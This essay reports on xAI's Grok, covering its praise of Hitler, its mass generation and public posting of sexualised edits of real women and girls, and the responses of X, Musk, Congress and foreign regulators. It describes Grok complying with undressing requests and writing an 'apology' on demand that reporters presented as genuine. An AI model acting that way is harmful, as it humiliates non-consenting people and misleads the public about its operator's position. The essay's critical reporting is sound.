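Musk's influence over Grok is strong but imprecise. A few lines of text can shift its average answer within hours, at almost no cost, but they cannot guarantee any particular answer and may have unintended effects. In *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci compares system prompts to guidelines and writes that language models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed". She understates what a nudge can do when a chatbot answers a huge number of people, but the third of answers that moved left supports her main point.

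None of this amounts to an AI trying to harm humanity. Grok praised Hitler without any plan to act on the praise, and it did not resist when xAI deleted the posts and stopped its replies. The "MechaHitler" episode does not show that a more powerful Grok would want to kill people. xAI switched Grok off easily, but that isn't reassuring, because the AI Musk warns about could prevent a shutdown.

The incidents bear more directly on whether xAI can be trusted to build such an AI. By xAI's own account, individuals changed what Grok told the public without approval in February and May. In July, an update restored instructions whose effects the company had not foreseen. A company with the same habits and a much more capable model could make a much worse mistake. Successful control is also dangerous if it means a powerful AI does exactly what one man wants. Musk's theory about curiosity offers no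 protection against that, because even a very curious AI can take his side.

Ordinary mistakes could cause harm sooner than an AI pursuing its own goals. Within a week of the Hitler posts, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the military had used a government version of Grok in a targeting system during its war with Iran. That version may have very different instructions from the one on X, but a mistake in them could kill people.

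## Grok's sexualised images and the silence of Congress

At the end of 2025, Grok began to harm individual people on a very large scale. According to The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), Musk announced on Christmas Eve that Grok could now edit images and videos. Users on X replied to photographs of women and girls by telling Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same threads. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, note that a woman whose post attracted these requests received a notification for each new picture. Some users had been making such requests since May 2025, so xAI had months of warning before it launched the new feature.

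Slate published "Something Abominable Is Happening on Elon Musk's X. Everyone in Congress Should Be Ashamed" on January 6, 2026. The byline is unconfirmed, though the article fits Pahwa's usual concern with ordinary harms. The writer describes users ordering Grok to undress women and girls, and complains that news outlets treated an "apology" written on request as Grok's own. The writer mainly criticises lawmakers for keeping quiet while governments went on using X.

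### The apology

The apology was for a sexualised image of two young girls that Grok had posted on December 28. It expressed regret, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. But a user had asked Grok to write it, and Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no acknowledgement of the problem from xAI, X's safety team or Musk. When someone else asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one telling critics to log off. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* compares the two requests and notes that many journalists reported the remorseful version.

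Slate's writer is right about this. A chatbot will express remorse if asked to, and neither text was evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. The line about a review was the worst part to repeat, because it suggested that the company had accepted fault and was working on a fix when it had announced neither. Defector's *Who's Responsible For Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot* made the same complaint and criticised Reuters by name. Reporters had a real story, but the evidence for it was the image Grok had posted, and they didn't need Grok's comment on it.

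### How many images

The Slate article appeared before anyone had a good count. The best figures came on January 22 in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Requests had risen sharply after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

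The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images containing women and the other to assess whether they were sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, judged about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which comes to just over three million across the whole period. This figure is higher than the Times's partly because it includes men and children. The group also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. In a third analysis, the French nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43 percent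 of images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times's estimate.

None of these figures counts victims. Some of the pictures showed invented people, as ArcaMax notes, and some users were presumably editing photographs of themselves. One woman might have been targeted by hundreds of requests. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

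The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and judging someone's age from a picture adds more error.

### What Musk and X replied

Musk first reacted on January 2, with a laughing emoji, according to Futurism (2026). X's safety team answered the next day that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) observed that the statement offered no apology for what Grok could do. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

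The threat was real. Masnick and Bode (2026) report on Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce such material, in some cases after X reported them, and that xAI sued one of its users in July. According to the Riverfront Times, the lawsuit revealed that the company had sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children over 73,000 reports in 2026. Someone who asks a chatbot for these images deserves a large share of the blame. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that existing criminal law covers much of this conduct.

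But punishing users doesn't clear the company. On an ordinary social network, users upload pictures made elsewhere. Here xAI's software made the pictures and Grok's own account published them. The American Prospect (2026) therefore thought it easy to argue that Grok was a publisher and not just a host. The distinction matters because Section 230, an American law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who helped write the law, says it doesn't protect what a chatbot produces. X's threat was also limited to illegal content, and an edited picture of an adult in swimwear can humiliate her without clearly breaking a criminal law.

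On January 14 Musk said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, "literally zero". He also blamed "adversarial hacking" and said that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. His denial could be true without answering the complaints, which were about sexualised images of children, most of which did not need to show nudity. It also covered only what Musk knew. A week earlier, AI Forensics had examined 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's separate website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed sexual activity by people who looked very young, which gave anyone running the company reason to investigate.

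The hacking excuse is even weaker, because most of the requests were a few plain words that anybody could type, and Grok complied. X took about two weeks to block the edits, despite the claim that bugs are fixed immediately. NOTUS, a Washington news site, also cites reports that Musk knew of internal policy changes that had allowed Grok to make and distribute these images.

X's first practical step, on January 8, was to limit image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of images. A subscription deters casual users, and payment details may make an abuser easier to trace. But X was now selling access to a tool it knew people were using for abuse, and nonpaying users could still edit images through another button on X or Grok's website and app.

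The January 14 measure was much better. X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* quotes X's statement that this applied to all users, paying or not. The Times found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced one-piece bathing suits. It also found that the restriction did not cover the app or website. In June, Grok was still generating and hosting sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people.

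Musk also said in his defence that critics wanted to suppress free speech. DiResta and Szóka answer that X's own rules already prohibited these images, and that a private company enforcing its rules isn't government censorship. The free-speech objection is stronger against a national ban on X, which would also block a lot of speech unrelated to Grok's images.

### Was Congress silent?

Slate's phrase "Everyone in Congress" was too broad even on the day it appeared. That morning's Axios newsletter (2026) mentioned American lawmakers among those warning of legal risk. In *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*, Wyden told Gizmodo that states should hold Musk accountable if the Justice Department would not. He and two other Democratic senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

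On January 13, a week after the article, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make sexually explicit AI images of them. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) reported that the outcry over Grok was adding pressure for the House to pass it too. The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes*. Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act* (2026) described the new bill as stuck in the House in April, and it was still not law in July.

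The bill also does not target AI developers, as one of its Republican sponsors, Representative Laurel Lee, told NOTUS. Republicans typically condemned the images and the people who asked for them, but few would criticise Musk's company. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, invited every Republican member to sign a letter demanding answers from Musk, but none did. House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026) announced the letter on January 16.

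Senator Josh Hawley said xAI should "probably not" face consequences, because he knew of no federal law it was breaking. This is an odd reason for a senator to give, since Congress can change federal law, though Hawley did want legislation to deter individual users. Representative Jay Obernolte asked where anyone would draw the line, since a good image model has to produce realistic pictures. X had already drawn one by blocking a particular kind of edit to photographs of real people, which did not require making Grok's pictures less realistic.

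Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, did demand guardrails, and the documents for a House Judiciary Committee hearing on February 4 include a copy of the Times investigation. In late January, DiResta and Szóka were still urging the Senate Judiciary Committee to hold hearings on whether existing law was adequate. Slate's charge is unfair to the Democrats who spoke up and to the senators who voted for the DEFIANCE Act, but it describes most leading Republicans' treatment of xAI quite well.

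Other governments acted faster. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and the government said a law against creating such images with AI would take effect that week. California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14 and also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

DiResta and Szóka say foreign regulators and public anger forced Musk to relent. The dates fit, but so much happened within a few days that the effects are hard to separate. The clearest evidence that blocking worked comes from Malaysia, which restored access on January 23 after X added safety measures. Indonesia followed on February 1. Investigations continued elsewhere, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3 (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). In June, Canada's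 privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

The Trump administration's response was worse than Congress's silence. When Britain threatened action against X, the State Department warned that "nothing is off the table" in defence of free speech.

Slate's complaint that governments kept using X is harder to judge. Leaving X would not have stopped Grok from making sexualised images, and an agency that left would have lost a way to reach the public, which could matter in an emergency. Still, official accounts are one reason people stay on X, so a government that threatens the company while posting its news there gives up some of its leverage.

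### What the Take It Down Act can do

Congress had legislated on this subject before the scandal. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, and President Trump signed it on May 19 of that year. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images, so it did not yet require X to take them down during the worst days of January. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after the victim reports it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek large penalties if they don't.

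The duty would have helped only a little. When a woman reports an explicit edit of her photograph, X has 48 hours to remove it and must make a reasonable effort to find identical copies. In the meantime, other people can view and save it. If someone asks Grok for a slightly different edit, that is a new image, and she has to report it too. The Act doesn't require Grok to refuse such requests. Many of the swimwear pictures probably fall outside the law, because its definition of an intimate image mostly covers nudity and sexual acts.

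Cruz thought that enforcing the Act would address the problem, but the Act was written for websites that host other people's uploads. The FTC is not known to have brought a case against X under the removal duty. Victims have gone to court themselves, including a group of Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March over fake nude images of them, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. The House passed a broader package on children's online safety on June 29, by 267 votes to 117, but its prospects in the Senate are poor, according to *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

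### A present harm

TIME's *Grok's deepfake crisis, explained* (2026) contrasts the technology industry's predictions that AI would surpass human intelligence in 2026 with AI's most visible use in the first week of that year, undressing women in images. People asked Grok for abusive pictures, and xAI had released a product that would make them and show them to the public. Grok had no plan of its own and wasn't resisting anyone's control, so understanding what went wrong doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

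Fake pictures still cause serious harm. The Office of Sen. Ossoff's *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites a middle school student who said, after AI-generated nudes of her classmates circulated, that people couldn't feel safe coming to school. Those pictures may not have come from Grok, but Grok made the same kind of abuse easier and showed the results to a much larger audience.

xAI could have stopped an image at several points. Its software could have refused the written request, declined to alter a photograph of a real person, or checked the finished picture before posting it. The last of these was clearly feasible, because the Times did something very similar afterwards, with two AI models and half a million images. A filter would have made mistakes and blocked some innocent beach photographs, which seems a small price.

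American law forbids possessing child sexual abuse material so strictly that a company may be afraid to test whether its model can produce any, and that difficulty deserves some sympathy. DiResta and Szóka support legal protection for good-faith testing. But the law did not stop xAI from testing whether Grok would undress an adult.

The weak safeguards also reflected choices about what product to sell. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes a flirtatious avatar that would strip on command and a "spicy" setting for images and videos. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, warned in the article that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material would face more gray areas. Adults may reasonably want a chatbot that produces sexual fiction or pictures of invented people. That makes it more important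 to protect real people who have not consented, and xAI added the main protection on X only after Grok had posted millions of images. On January 6, the day of the Slate article, X's head of product announced that engagement had just reached the highest level in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures.
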